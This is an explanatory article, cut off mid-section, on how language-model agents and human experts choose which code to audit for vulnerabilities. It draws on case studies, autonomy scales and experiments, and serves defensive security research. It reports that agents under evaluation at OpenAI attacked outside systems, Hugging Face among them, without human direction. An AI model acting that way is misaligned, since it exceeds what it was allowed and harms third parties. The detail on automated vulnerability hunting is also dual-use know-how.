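# How language-model agents choose which code to audit for vulnerabilities

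## Why auditors must choose where to look

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owners never intended, such as give up private data, crash or run the attacker's code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. A security audit is a deliberate search for vulnerabilities. For decades people did most of the searching, with some help from automatic tools, but in 2026 language models took over much of it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, most of them found with AI, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

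Large programs contain far more code than anyone can examine closely. This is true even for models, because close examination costs money and someone has to check the findings. An audit therefore starts with a decision about where to look. Experienced people have usually made that decision, often by instinct. How well can AI systems make it without human help?

### One audit from start to finish

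In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to audit Firefox. People chose Firefox because they wanted a hard test, and it is both complicated and among the best-tested open-source programs in the world. It also has hundreds of millions of users, who regularly open pages from strangers. People then chose which part to audit, the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs that web pages carry. They chose the engine because an analyst can study it apart from the rest of the browser and because it has a wide attack surface. A program's attack surface is the parts of it that an attacker can supply with input or otherwise influence, and the engine's is wide because any website can give it code to run.

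A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a code browser, compiler or debugger and acting on the results. The prompts, tools and control program that people build around the model are its scaffold. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) contrasts agents with classifiers, which label a fixed fragment of code. An agent can move around a whole repository (a project's full set of source files) and test its guesses as it goes.

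After twenty minutes, Claude reported a "use after free", an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, which may let an attacker fill that memory with their own data. The finding was only a candidate, meaning a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. A researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, two colleagues also confirmed it, and the team filed a report in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a proposed fix. By then, Claude had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla asked for all of them in bulk. The whole effort covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity.

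The stages are to pick a project, pick a part of it, form a suspicion, confirm it by running the program, and report it. At Anthropic, people chose the project and the part to start with. Other teams divide the work differently. Mozilla gives each agent a single target file, and chooses the files and functions by "a mix of human judgement and automated signals". Peter Stöckli of GitHub, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), describes agents that list a project's components and entry points, and note what most of them are for, before looking for flaws.

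Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, left more of the choice to the model. They had Claude rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started agents on the highest-rated files first. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Parsers turn raw bytes, such as an image file or a network packet, into structures the rest of the program can use. Auditors are drawn to them because an attacker often writes those bytes.

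OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, recommends that newcomers start with a short prompt and a hint about where to look, so the person writing the prompt has to know enough to supply the hint.

### Older tools need a target too

Long before language models, auditors automated the search with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. For a video library such as FFmpeg, the inputs are millions of random video files. A fuzzer usually cannot use a program the way a person does, so somebody writes a harness, a small program that feeds the generated inputs to a chosen part of the software. Whoever writes the harness therefore chooses what gets tested, because a fuzzer never tests code that no harness leads to. Auditors then check coverage, the record of which lines or branches ran during testing.

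Coverage is also limited because tests can run a line a million times without trying the one input that breaks it. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed a flaw in FFmpeg that had been exploitable since 2010, because triggering it required a video frame cut into 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful.

Many memory errors also do damage without crashing the program. A sanitizer is a tool that turns such errors into visible crashes. Sanitizers are important for AI audits because they give the agent a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Carlini and colleagues credit the best-known one, AddressSanitizer, for the fact that all 112 of the Firefox reports described real bugs, although not all of them mattered for security. Mozilla's early experiments, in which older models read code without running anything, produced too many false alarms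 to be worth scaling up.

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by searching for patterns that tend to indicate trouble. It can cover every file with little effort, but it needs a pattern to search for, and some flaws don't have one. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function changed a timeout setting without rejecting callers who had read-only permission. Every line in it was correct, and only someone who knew that comparable functions in the library perform this check would notice that it was missing. Judging that one function properly therefore requires reading a fair amount of code elsewhere.

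### How much code there is

Wireshark, a program that records and decodes network traffic, has about 4.9 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. The figure comes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automatic bug-finding systems. The smallest project in the contest, the image library libexif, has 16,000 lines. Someone who read a thousand lines every day would finish libexif in about two weeks and Wireshark in about thirteen years.

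The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is even larger. Version 7.2 has about 43.2 million lines, according to sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, but that total includes every line of every tracked file, so it overstates the gap with Wireshark. A file in the kernel's source lists who maintains each part, and the security researcher Gross counts roughly 3,000 subsystems in it. Gross also listed about 2,700 popular open-source repositories that an auditor might consider before getting to the kernel's subsystems. In an October 2025 talk, Gross argued that finding bugs was often no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part was deciding which code deserved attention.

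Agents read much faster than people, but careful agent runs cost money. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD for just under $20,000, or about $20 a run. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run it would be. In *Linux Kernel 7.1-rc2*, 5ujinkang counts 63,353 source files in a recent kernel. One run on each file, at the OpenBSD price, would cost nearly $1.3 million. OpenSSF warns that a single pass will probably miss things that later passes would find, so even one run per file would not be enough.

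Armillotta and colleagues conclude that the first problem at this scale is deciding which code to analyze in depth. They argue that reading everything closely uses most of the budget on irrelevant code and can still obscure the facts that matter.

### How few functions are vulnerable

*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives one vulnerable function in every 500 as an example of the rate in C code written by experienced developers. Its data from individual projects show similarly low rates. The messaging program Pidgin has 29 functions labelled vulnerable and 8,612 labelled secure, and the media player VLC has 43 and 6,113. These labels are based on public vulnerability records, which omit undiscovered vulnerabilities, so the true share must be somewhat higher.

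A function is vulnerable only if it contains a mistake, an attacker's data can reach that mistake, and the result does some harm. Some functions are too simple to get wrong, and many others never handle outside data. Stöckli gives the example of a library function that executes commands, which may work exactly as intended and becomes exploitable only if untrusted data can flow into it. In heavily audited software, earlier auditors have also removed most of the easy bugs.

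When vulnerabilities are rare, a model that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model catches 90% of the vulnerable functions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 18 vulnerable functions and 499 sound ones, so its precision, the share of flagged functions that are actually vulnerable, is about 3.5%.

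Now suppose the list is first cut to the 1,000 most promising functions, and 18 of the 20 vulnerable ones remain, a ranking recall of 90%. The same model then flags about 16 real vulnerabilities and 49 false ones, so about one report in four is correct. The amount of code to read also falls by nine tenths, but two vulnerabilities are lost before the model can examine them. These numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff, and they probably make the method look better than it is, because functions that look dangerous enough to make the list also tend to cause more false alarms.

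False alarms take up people's time because someone usually has to deal with them. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout built a system around Claude models and used it to search ten pieces of networking software. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Of the 362 initial findings, 99 turned out to be vulnerabilities. The 90-hour total, which excludes the work of building the system, still compares well with the roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project that covered 14 such pieces of software.

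A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft on six open-source projects had a far steeper drop, from thousands of raw findings to 99 reports fit to send, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The Czech news site Volný gives the raw count as 9,791 in *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Duplicates account for some of the drop, so it is not a false-alarm rate, but people or machines still had to sort through all the findings.

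### When someone else has picked the code

A model that finds both the vulnerable code and the bug in it shows more offensive capability, meaning usefulness to an attacker, than one that finds a bug in code it was given. If an expert must first point to the right function, the supply of experts limits how many targets an attacker can work through. A system that finds the function itself could go through Gross's 2,700 repositories without supervision.

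Tests of a single bug show the difference, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the vulnerable function, added some context about where its data came from, and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw, though Fort says this is not autonomous discovery. The result is weaker still because, when Fort gave six of the models the repaired function, three reported a vulnerability in every run. Those three models' reports are therefore little help in telling the flawed version from the repaired one.

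Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) varied how much code the models were given. When given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, though it usually named the function after a wrong first answer. When given only the function, both models identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. Even the whole-file test was easier than searching the entire operating system, because somebody had already picked out the file.

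Agents also find more bugs when they are told what to look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. The model reviewed the source code as an agent and rediscovered 11 of the bugs unaided and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check.

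There is a serious objection to all this, which is that a cheap enough model need not choose. Fort, in *System Over Model*, ran a very small model over every source file of the FreeBSD kernel, some 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The bill for that scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests came to less than $100. The scanner was not an agent: it took each file in turn, wrote a short briefing on it, looked for memory errors and then reviewed its own findings. In a separate test with this method GPT-5.4 caught the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three from the whole file, where Semgrep's bare prompt had managed two in eight, so some of the difficulty Semgrep measured lay in the prompt. (Both companies sell security tools, and each result suits its publisher's product.)

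The kernel scan found real bugs that the maintainers had not known about. But hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review, and many of them were wrong. Fort sorted the remaining findings by the scanner's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40.

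## What counts as choosing a target unaided

Nobody told Fort's scanner where in the FreeBSD kernel to look, but Fort had picked FreeBSD, written prompts tuned to memory errors in C, and decided how many of the findings to examine. Whether the scan was unaided depends on which of those decisions one cares about. Claims about other systems are ambiguous in the same way. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all of its bugs without human intervention after an initial prompt. That describes human involvement during the runs, but people had already chosen the projects.

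*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates systems on a scale from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5. At A3 an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4 the agent needs no intervention once someone has given it a target, and at A5 it also picks its own targets. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. The scale works well for autonomy in general, but A4 covers a very wide range of tasks. An agent that searches a 16,000-line library and one that searches an entire operating system both qualify, though the second has far more code to choose from.

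A finer scale can start from what the agent receives before it begins:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|
| The vulnerable function | Whether there is a flaw, and what it is |
| A file | Which function to suspect |
| A code change | What the change affects, and which of those effects could be harmful |
| A similar past bug | Where else the same mistake might occur |
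| A harness | Which code behind that interface to examine, and which inputs to try |
| A whole repository | Which parts an attacker can reach, and which of them deserve close reading |
| Only an instruction to find something worth attacking | Which software to examine, and then everything above |

The rows are ordered roughly from most help to least, but the order of the middle rows isn't strict. A code change can touch one line or a hundred files, and a past bug indicates what kind of mistake to look for more than where to look.

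People also give help that doesn't concern location. In some of the small-model tests, Fort added hints such as advice to consider wraparound, where a number grows too large and starts again from the bottom of its range. Fort therefore calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an autonomous scan. As *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in how software components communicate, withdrew guidance about the flaw and the steps to exploit it, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 48.8% to 12.5%. But one agent in *CVE-Bench* (2025) did better without a description of the bug, because it could go after easier bugs.

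A useful test of whether something counts as help is whether the person would have supplied it even if the bug were somewhere else. If so, it reveals nothing about the bug's location.

### Heelan's ksmbd finding

A well-known case from May 2025 shows how the test works. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a zero-day in ksmbd with o3, an OpenAI model. Ksmbd is a file server in the Linux kernel that computers reach over a network through the SMB protocol. Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand and had already found several bugs, including a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, an authentication system. Heelan wanted to know whether o3 could find that bug too.

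Heelan chose the project, the subsystem and the code. SMB clients send commands, such as one to set up a session, and ksmbd has a handler for each. Heelan gave o3 the session-setup handler, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and passes them to handlers. This came to about 3,300 lines. The prompt described ksmbd's architecture and the threats it faces, told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no scaffold or tools, so it was answering a prompt rather than acting as an agent.

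Heelan ran the same query 100 times, and o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 runs. In 66 runs it reported that there was no bug, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false alarms (the three figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Heelan then supplied the handlers for every command, which brought the total to about 12,000 lines, and ran o3 on this code 100 times. It found the Kerberos bug once. The drop from eight hits is probably real, but its size is uncertain. One hit in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate between almost zero and about 5%, and eight hits with a rate between about 3.5% and 15%.

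These numbers give a rough idea of how much the hint helped. o3 read about 41,000 lines for each time it found the bug in the small test and 1.2 million in the large one, 29 times as many. But an automatic system would not know which handler held the bug and would have to try them all. If each handler's slice were about the same size, slicing would require less reading only if there were fewer than about 29 handlers. That threshold could easily be several times too high or too low because it is based on a single hit.

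Heelan argued that there was no point in hand-picking functions unless one could say how a program would pick them. A program could follow the rule "expand each command handler", but Heelan set the depth at three levels because the Kerberos bug required three. A system without that information would also have to choose the depth. Gross later built a tool, Slice, that assembles the relevant code automatically. It rediscovers the use-after-free bug from Heelan's post for about $3 a run, but that bug was already public when Gross built the tool.

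The new flaw appeared among the reports from the larger test. The logoff handler frees the record of the current user while another connection may still be using it. In the small test, Heelan gave o3 a strong hint by supplying the session-setup handler on its own, which he would not have done if the Kerberos bug had been elsewhere. But he assembled the 12,000 lines for the larger test without knowing about the logoff flaw, and would have supplied the same lines if the logoff handler had been sound, so o3 picked out that handler from those lines itself.

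o3 still had plenty of help. Heelan had narrowed 40-odd million lines of kernel to 12,000 and named the type of bug, and the new flaw closely resembles the old one because both involve freeing the same record. Heelan also had to spot the good report among the bad ones, a ratio of about 1 to 50 by Heelan's estimate. The finding sits a little below "a file" on the scale above. It is good evidence that o3 could reason about two connections interfering with each other, but weak evidence that it could have picked ksmbd as a target on its own.

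### Harnesses, assigned files and remembered knowledge

An agent that starts from a fuzzing harness has been given a hint about where to look, because someone already judged that interface worth testing and worked out how to call it. The agent also knows that outside data can reach that code. Carlini and colleagues regularly test models on about a thousand repositories from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Both models were given the same entry points, so the gap reflects what they did after their starting points had been chosen for them.

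An existing harness can also be a poor hint about where to look. Fuzzers have usually been running popular harnesses for years and have already found the easy bugs in the code those harnesses reach. A harness may even steer an agent away from the flaw. When Google Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, investigated why fuzzing had missed a bug in the database SQLite, it found that one standard harness left out the vulnerable component. An agent that writes its own harnesses doesn't get this hint. Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, think agents can write harnesses for an entire codebase, in which case the agent would again be choosing the interface itself.

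Assigning an agent to every source file gives the system as a whole no information about where to look, even though each agent is pointed at a file. InfoQ (2026) describes a short script that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used to search the Linux kernel. It started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once for every source file, each time with a hint to look at that file. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* explains that the hints were meant to stop Claude from finding the same bug repeatedly. Carlini would have given the same hints wherever the bugs were.

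Carlini ran agents on every file, so the agents didn't choose files and his results don't show whether they choose well. Credit for choosing a target should go to whichever part of the system ruled code out. In Mythos Preview's usual scaffold, the model rates the files, so the choice is the model's even though each agent is told where to start. At Mozilla, people ruled out some of the code, so they share the credit. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues used a grid that paired each module on a list with each type of bug. The list would be a hint only if it left out some modules, and a strong one if an expert drew it up.

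What a model remembers about famous projects from training is harder to judge, but it should count as part of the agent's ability. When Project Zero's agent needed a feature of SQLite to build a test, it often chose a suitable one without searching, and the team remarked that it seemed to know SQLite better than they did. We wouldn't call a human expert's audit assisted because the expert had used the software before. Results that depend on this knowledge may not carry over to other code, though, since a model that picks well in SQLite may do worse in a company's private code.

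If a model remembers the bug itself, it already has the answer. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days for this reason, since a flaw that nobody has reported cannot have been in the training data. This is strong evidence that the model did not remember the flaw, but weaker evidence that it chose where to look unaided, because a model can remember that a component has a bad record, go there, and find something new. For example, ksmbd came near the top of Gross's ranking of kernel subsystems in October 2025, after what Gross calls a year of heavy research attention. A ranking of famous code cannot show whether the model recognised a network-facing server inside the kernel as dangerous or repeated ksmbd's reputation.

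### Choosing a project, a region and a suspicion

Target selection involves three abilities that people often speak of as one skill: choosing a project; choosing a region within it, such as a subsystem, file or function; and choosing which suspicions to pursue. An agent can be good at one and bad at another.

Choosing a project depends as much on the harm its bugs could cause as on how likely it is to have them. Gross had a model rank the 2,700 repositories by how widely people use them, whether they do security-sensitive work and whether they parse untrusted input. The Linux kernel came first, and the database Redis was near the top. Both are sensible choices that almost anyone in the field would have made. Gross supplied the criteria, judged the lists by whether they looked right, and adjusted the prompt when they didn't, so the ranking partly reflects Gross's own judgement. The talk does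 not compare the yield from highly ranked projects with the yield from the rest.

There is stronger evidence that agents can choose a project without a list. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to outside systems without human direction and, over days to weeks, found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in them. Their victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and the evaluator METR both confirmed the events. Lbath and colleagues count this as A5, and they note similar events with models from Anthropic and Meta. The successful attacks are little evidence of how well agents choose, since the agents may have passed over better targets.

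A test that Semgrep ran on an old OpenBSD flaw, with eight runs per model, shows that a model can have one of the other two abilities without the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the whole file, it missed the vulnerable function every time. When it received only that function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three parts in every run, so it could analyse the code but had not picked it out of the file. Qwen 3.6-plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned the right function in all eight whole-file runs but made it the main finding only once. In the other seven, it put a different suspicion first, and anyone who acted only on its top answer would have missed the bug.

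Bajaj and colleagues found that the way agents form suspicions also matters. They studied Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware. They had no source code, so they used a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source from a finished program. Agents that went straight to the decompiled code tended to fix on common patterns, such as reads through a pointer, and sometimes ignored what the driver was for. In the team's own procedure, agents first found where a driver accepts input, and people then suggested which locations and types of bug to focus on. Next, the agents described the driver's features and guessed what might go wrong, without looking at the implementation. When they then read the code with these notes, their suspicions seemed to be broader, though most were still false.

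Running the code does not always show which suspected vulnerabilities deserve attention. The same team's agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration they had run against a local copy. A second round of automatic review eliminated half of the reports, and people checked the rest by hand. Many of those were still false alarms. One report correctly described a way to expose passwords for a company's cloud accounts, but only a developer who already had access to the company's code could trigger it. The agent had not worked out who could obtain the passwords.

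## How expert researchers choose targets

Experienced auditors have written down only part of how they choose targets, which makes it hard to judge an agent's choices by comparing them with theirs. *Needles at Scale* (Bommarito, 2026) describes target selection in Windows research as still largely a matter of intuition, reputation ("SMB is juicy") and text search. Gross describes following "code smell" when comparing two versions of a program to find the function that a security fix repaired. This works when a patch changes fewer than about ten functions, because an analyst can keep them all in mind. One patch to SonicWall's firewall software changed about 1,500 functions, which Gross estimates would take a person hours or even days to search.

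### Working from inputs, suspicious code or the design

The textbook *The Art of Software Security Assessment* (Dowd, McDonald and Schuh, 2006) sorts auditing strategies into three families: code comprehension, candidate points and design generalization.

Code comprehension means reading code to understand it. An auditor can start where outside data enters the program and follow that data forward, asking at each step what a malicious value could do, or can read through a single module, algorithm or class. *Security Code Review* (Švenda, 2019), a university lecture based on the book, describes reading a module line by line without following its calls to other functions. This works for short modules, but it is exhausting, and people start to overlook things after a while.

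Candidate point strategies start from code that looks risky. The auditor lists such places, perhaps using a static analysis tool or a text search for functions that programmers often misuse, and then checks whether an attacker can influence each one. An auditor who has learned which mistakes recur in a particular program can search for those too.

Design generalization means working out from the code what the program is supposed to do, then looking for flaws in that design or places where the code departs from it. McCamant's *Auditing, fuzzing, defenses*, another lecture based on the book, lists several versions, including testing hypotheses about the system and checking whether the code conforms to its design. Design generalization is probably the best way to find flaws like the missing permission check in libvirt.

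Auditors mix these strategies. In *Review It*, a guide written at Microsoft in the early 2000s, Howard looks for buffer overruns (writes past the end of a block of memory) in two ways. He follows data forward from every entry point, which is thorough but very slow. He also searches for dangerous constructs and traces the data back to its source, which takes less reading but can only find mistakes that resemble something on the auditor's list of such constructs.

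Time limits how much code an auditor can examine. Both lecturers say a professional covers 100 to 1,000 lines an hour. At that rate, the 12,000 lines of ksmbd that Heelan gave to o3 would take one person between a day and a half and three weeks. Auditors are therefore supposed to stop regularly and reconsider what they are working on. Švenda's questions for these pauses include whether the auditor is working on the most security-relevant components and whether they have become sidetracked. McCamant advises looking mostly at one function at a time, since following long chains of calls often isn't the best use of time.

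Some experts advise against selecting targets at all. Dowd, Mehta and Wheeler (2006), in *The Science of Code Auditing*, list "Leave no code unaudited" among the conditions for success. They reason that the vast majority of code is fine, and that an auditor who assumes how something works will either miss bugs or report bugs that don't exist. Their procedure still starts with particular code. It first marks the places where data arrives from the network, files and other processes, along with the routines that manage memory, and works outwards from there. This order matters little if the auditor finishes the whole program, but otherwise it determines which code goes unread.

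### The criteria, and where the information comes from

Howard decides how long to review a piece of code by asking ten yes-or-no questions about it. Code with more than three or four "yes" answers gets a deeper review, and code that runs by default and listens on the network gets a great deal of time.

About half of the questions can be answered from source code alone: whether the code is in C or C++, whether it listens on a network interface, whether people can use that interface without logging in, whether it handles private data, and whether other programs can reuse it. The rest depend mostly on how people install the software or on its history. They include whether the code runs by default or with special privileges, whether it has had vulnerabilities before, and whether security researchers are already studying it.

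The same division runs through the criteria that experts use more generally:

| Criterion | What source code can show | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to attackers | Network listeners, file parsers, login checks | Whether people switch the feature on, and what shields it |
| Complexity | Almost everything, including size, branching and intricate file formats | Very little |
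| Past bugs | Old fixes, if the commit history comes with the code | Vulnerability databases and unpublished reports |
| Recent change | Nothing from a single snapshot, nearly everything from the commit history | Whether anyone reviewed the change closely |
| Neglect by other testers | Which parts have tests or fuzzing harnesses | Who has already audited the code, and how thoroughly |
| Impact | What data and privileges the code handles | How many people run it, and what they use it to protect |
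| The researcher's familiarity | Nothing | The researcher's own experience |

An agent can also use information beyond the middle column. With web access it can look up past vulnerabilities, and a repository often includes default settings and installation scripts. But only the people who run the software know some facts about its deployment. The false alarm about cloud passwords, described above, came from misjudging this kind of fact.

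Dowd, Mehta and Wheeler say that audits go better the more the auditor knows about the machine, the operating system and its programming interfaces. Familiarity also makes some targets easier to try, because the auditor already has tools that work on them. A model's nearest equivalent to this familiarity is what it has retained from training.

Experts read some of these criteria in opposite ways. Howard counts close scrutiny by security researchers as a reason to review code more deeply, but people hunting for new bugs often prefer code that others have ignored. Dowd, Mehta and Wheeler note that finished closed-source programs may have had less review, and that the flaws remaining in public source code are often subtle. Gross quotes an account of a bug that lasted in Samba, another SMB server, because its developers considered the code dead and never looked at it.

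The auditors probably disagree because their jobs differ. A software company wants to fix the vulnerabilities outsiders are likely to find next, while an independent researcher wants to find the ones others have missed. Telling an agent only to "find vulnerabilities" doesn't specify which goal to pursue, and a ranking that suits one could be poor for the other.

The age of code also has no fixed place in a ranking of targets. In a later column, Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing*, Howard puts old code first for review. Google Project Zero, by contrast, gave its agent recent commits to SQLite after removing the trivial ones. Both choices are reasonable, since old code may predate precautions that programmers now take routinely, and new code has had less testing.

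Project Zero chose SQLite partly because Team Atlanta, a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge, had found a null-pointer dereference there (an error in which a program tries to use an empty memory address). Project Zero wanted to see whether it could find something more serious. Its researchers also remark that when people search by hand for variants of a known bug, understanding that bug often leads them to other problems in the same codebase. A past bug can therefore be a good reason to study a component even if nobody expects the same mistake to recur.

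### Interviews and a controlled experiment

Researchers have studied how people look for vulnerabilities more than how they decide where to look. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people: testers, who examine software before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. Both groups followed much the same process. They gathered information, learned how the program worked, mapped its attack surface, explored it, recognised vulnerabilities and reported them. Votipka and colleagues attributed the differences in the groups' results largely to experience.

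That process begins once somebody has a program to study. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, added an earlier step for choosing one, which they call targeting. They express the choice as a formula:

P = (L × V) − (T × S)

P is the predicted profit from a target, L the likelihood of success, V the value of success, T the time needed and S the skill needed. The formula is more a guide to thinking than something to calculate, since skill has no obvious unit. But it accounts for how much trouble a target will be, which Howard's list leaves out. Anthropic's choice of Firefox's self-contained JavaScript engine reflects the same concern. The formula also suggests that experts' habits may not suit agents, because agents can read code with little effort, which makes less promising targets worth trying.

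Nosco and colleagues believe hackers are biased towards picking one piece of software and working hard on it before they have any sign that the work will succeed. They tested the alternative in November 2019 with 12 US Cyber Command staff, divided into two teams of six with similar experience. The software was a four-year-old release of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers.

The teams each spent four working days on a depth-first search and four on a breadth-first search, in opposite orders. The depth-first search had only two targets, OpenWrt's remote-login server and its web server. The experimenters picked these because both listen on the network by default, so someone searching depth-first would be most likely to choose them. In the breadth-first search, team members could choose from about 1,000 other packages. Their leader encouraged them to pick tasks they could finish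 in two hours and to give up quickly when they got stuck.

The experimenters then ran each of the teams' fuzzing harnesses in three 24-hour trials. The depth-first harnesses found about three bugs per trial for one team and four for the other. The breadth-first harnesses found about 31 and 44.

Most of this elevenfold difference came from the number of harnesses, with 103 built breadth-first and 20 depth-first. Each breadth-first harness also found about twice as many bugs as each depth-first one. That is consistent with the two network servers being harder targets, but it could also be because people working breadth-first were able to skip anything awkward to test.

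The result has some weaknesses. Nosco and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.02, but the comparisons within and between individual teams gave p-values from 0.032 to 0.038. Only the two teams' combined results met the threshold, with a p-value of 0.002. The team leaders were also investigators on the study, which favoured the breadth-first approach. Most of the people who applied to take part had less than a year's experience, so the experiment mainly concerns beginners using fuzzers.

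Another objection is that a thousand packages contain more bugs than two. Nosco and colleagues agree, and reply that this is why breadth works. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find as many bugs as possible, but for protecting routers, a bug in a remote-login server that strangers can contact may matter more than a dozen in packages that few people install. The breadth-first teams found several out-of-bounds writes, a dangerous kind of memory error, and the depth-first teams found none, but the comparison doesn't account for how many routers each bug would expose.

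Studying a famous target in depth can succeed. Nosco and colleagues cite Project Zero researchers who found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, after building their own tools and learning how to test its underlying libraries.

Experts' published advice agrees that code exposed to attackers should be audited early, but disagrees about how the code's age and the attention it has received from others should affect the choice. None of the evidence in this section measures how often experts' choices fail or how often two experts would choose the same files. Calculating a failure rate would require a record of the targets that researchers tried and abandoned, and they mostly write about the ones where they found something.

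### Comparing experts' choices with a model's

No published study appears to have had experts and a model choose code from the same codebase and then checked whose choices contained more vulnerabilities. Gross's rankings come fairly close, but they agree with an expert partly because Gross tuned the prompt.

Bommarito used a cheap model to help cut 7.2 million Windows functions to a shortlist of about 22,000. Bommarito gave the model a summary of each function, including its name and the functions it calls, rather than the code itself. Bommarito doesn't compare the shortlist with experts' picks, and leaves open whether it would lead to more bugs than an uninformed search. Spot checks also turned up doubtful ratings, where the model sometimes rated a function as remotely reachable because it looked like a parser, even when it was more than 40 calls from any entry point and nothing showed that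 network data reached it.

Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, try to write down what experienced reviewers do implicitly. They used AI to analyse the causes of more than 170 past vulnerabilities and turned the results into rules about where to look, based on the role of a file, the role of a function and the kind of data it handles. A ranking based on these rules beat random choice, a standard complexity measure and the density of static-analysis warnings, but Kawakoya and colleagues did not test it against human reviewers. A human analyst also shaped the rules, noticing that a list of common flaws didn't show an auditor where to start and deciding when the categories were good enough. Without this guidance, the AI tended to split the categories too finely and had no stopping point.

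Several studies compare people with models on security work, but not on how they choose code to audit. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a contest in which the organisers supply the challenges. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) covers attacks on running machines in a live university network rather than on source files.

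*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) includes a comparison of language models with seven human experts on preliminary security risk analysis, a quick first look for possible risks. A general-purpose model was less accurate than the experts, but a model fine-tuned for the task beat six of them. The expert who made the most mistakes, 14, scored better than a colleague once the mistakes were weighted by severity. Severity also matters in any test of target selection, because two auditors could skip the same number of vulnerable files, with one missing the login server and the other missing a tool that nobody uses.

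Researchers could adapt the OpenWrt experiment to make the missing comparison between experts and agents. Nosco and colleagues chose an old release partly so that later fixes would help them identify the bugs people found. A new study could give experts and agents the same old release and budget, record which files each chose to read, and then check those files against later fixes. The fixes would have to be newer than the model's training data, and they would still omit any vulnerabilities that nobody had found.

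## Finding attacker-reachable inputs and trust boundaries in source code

Experts agree that audits should examine exposed code early, so an agent working without human help has to find that code. To do so, it needs a more precise definition of "attack surface" than "the parts of a program that an attacker can influence".

### Measuring an attack surface

Howard made the first measurement of an attack surface at Microsoft. He listed features of Windows that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, weighted each by how likely it was to be attacked, and added up the weights, which were based on expert knowledge of Windows. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe trying the method on four versions of Linux. They found no systematic way to choose weights, so they counted every feature equally.

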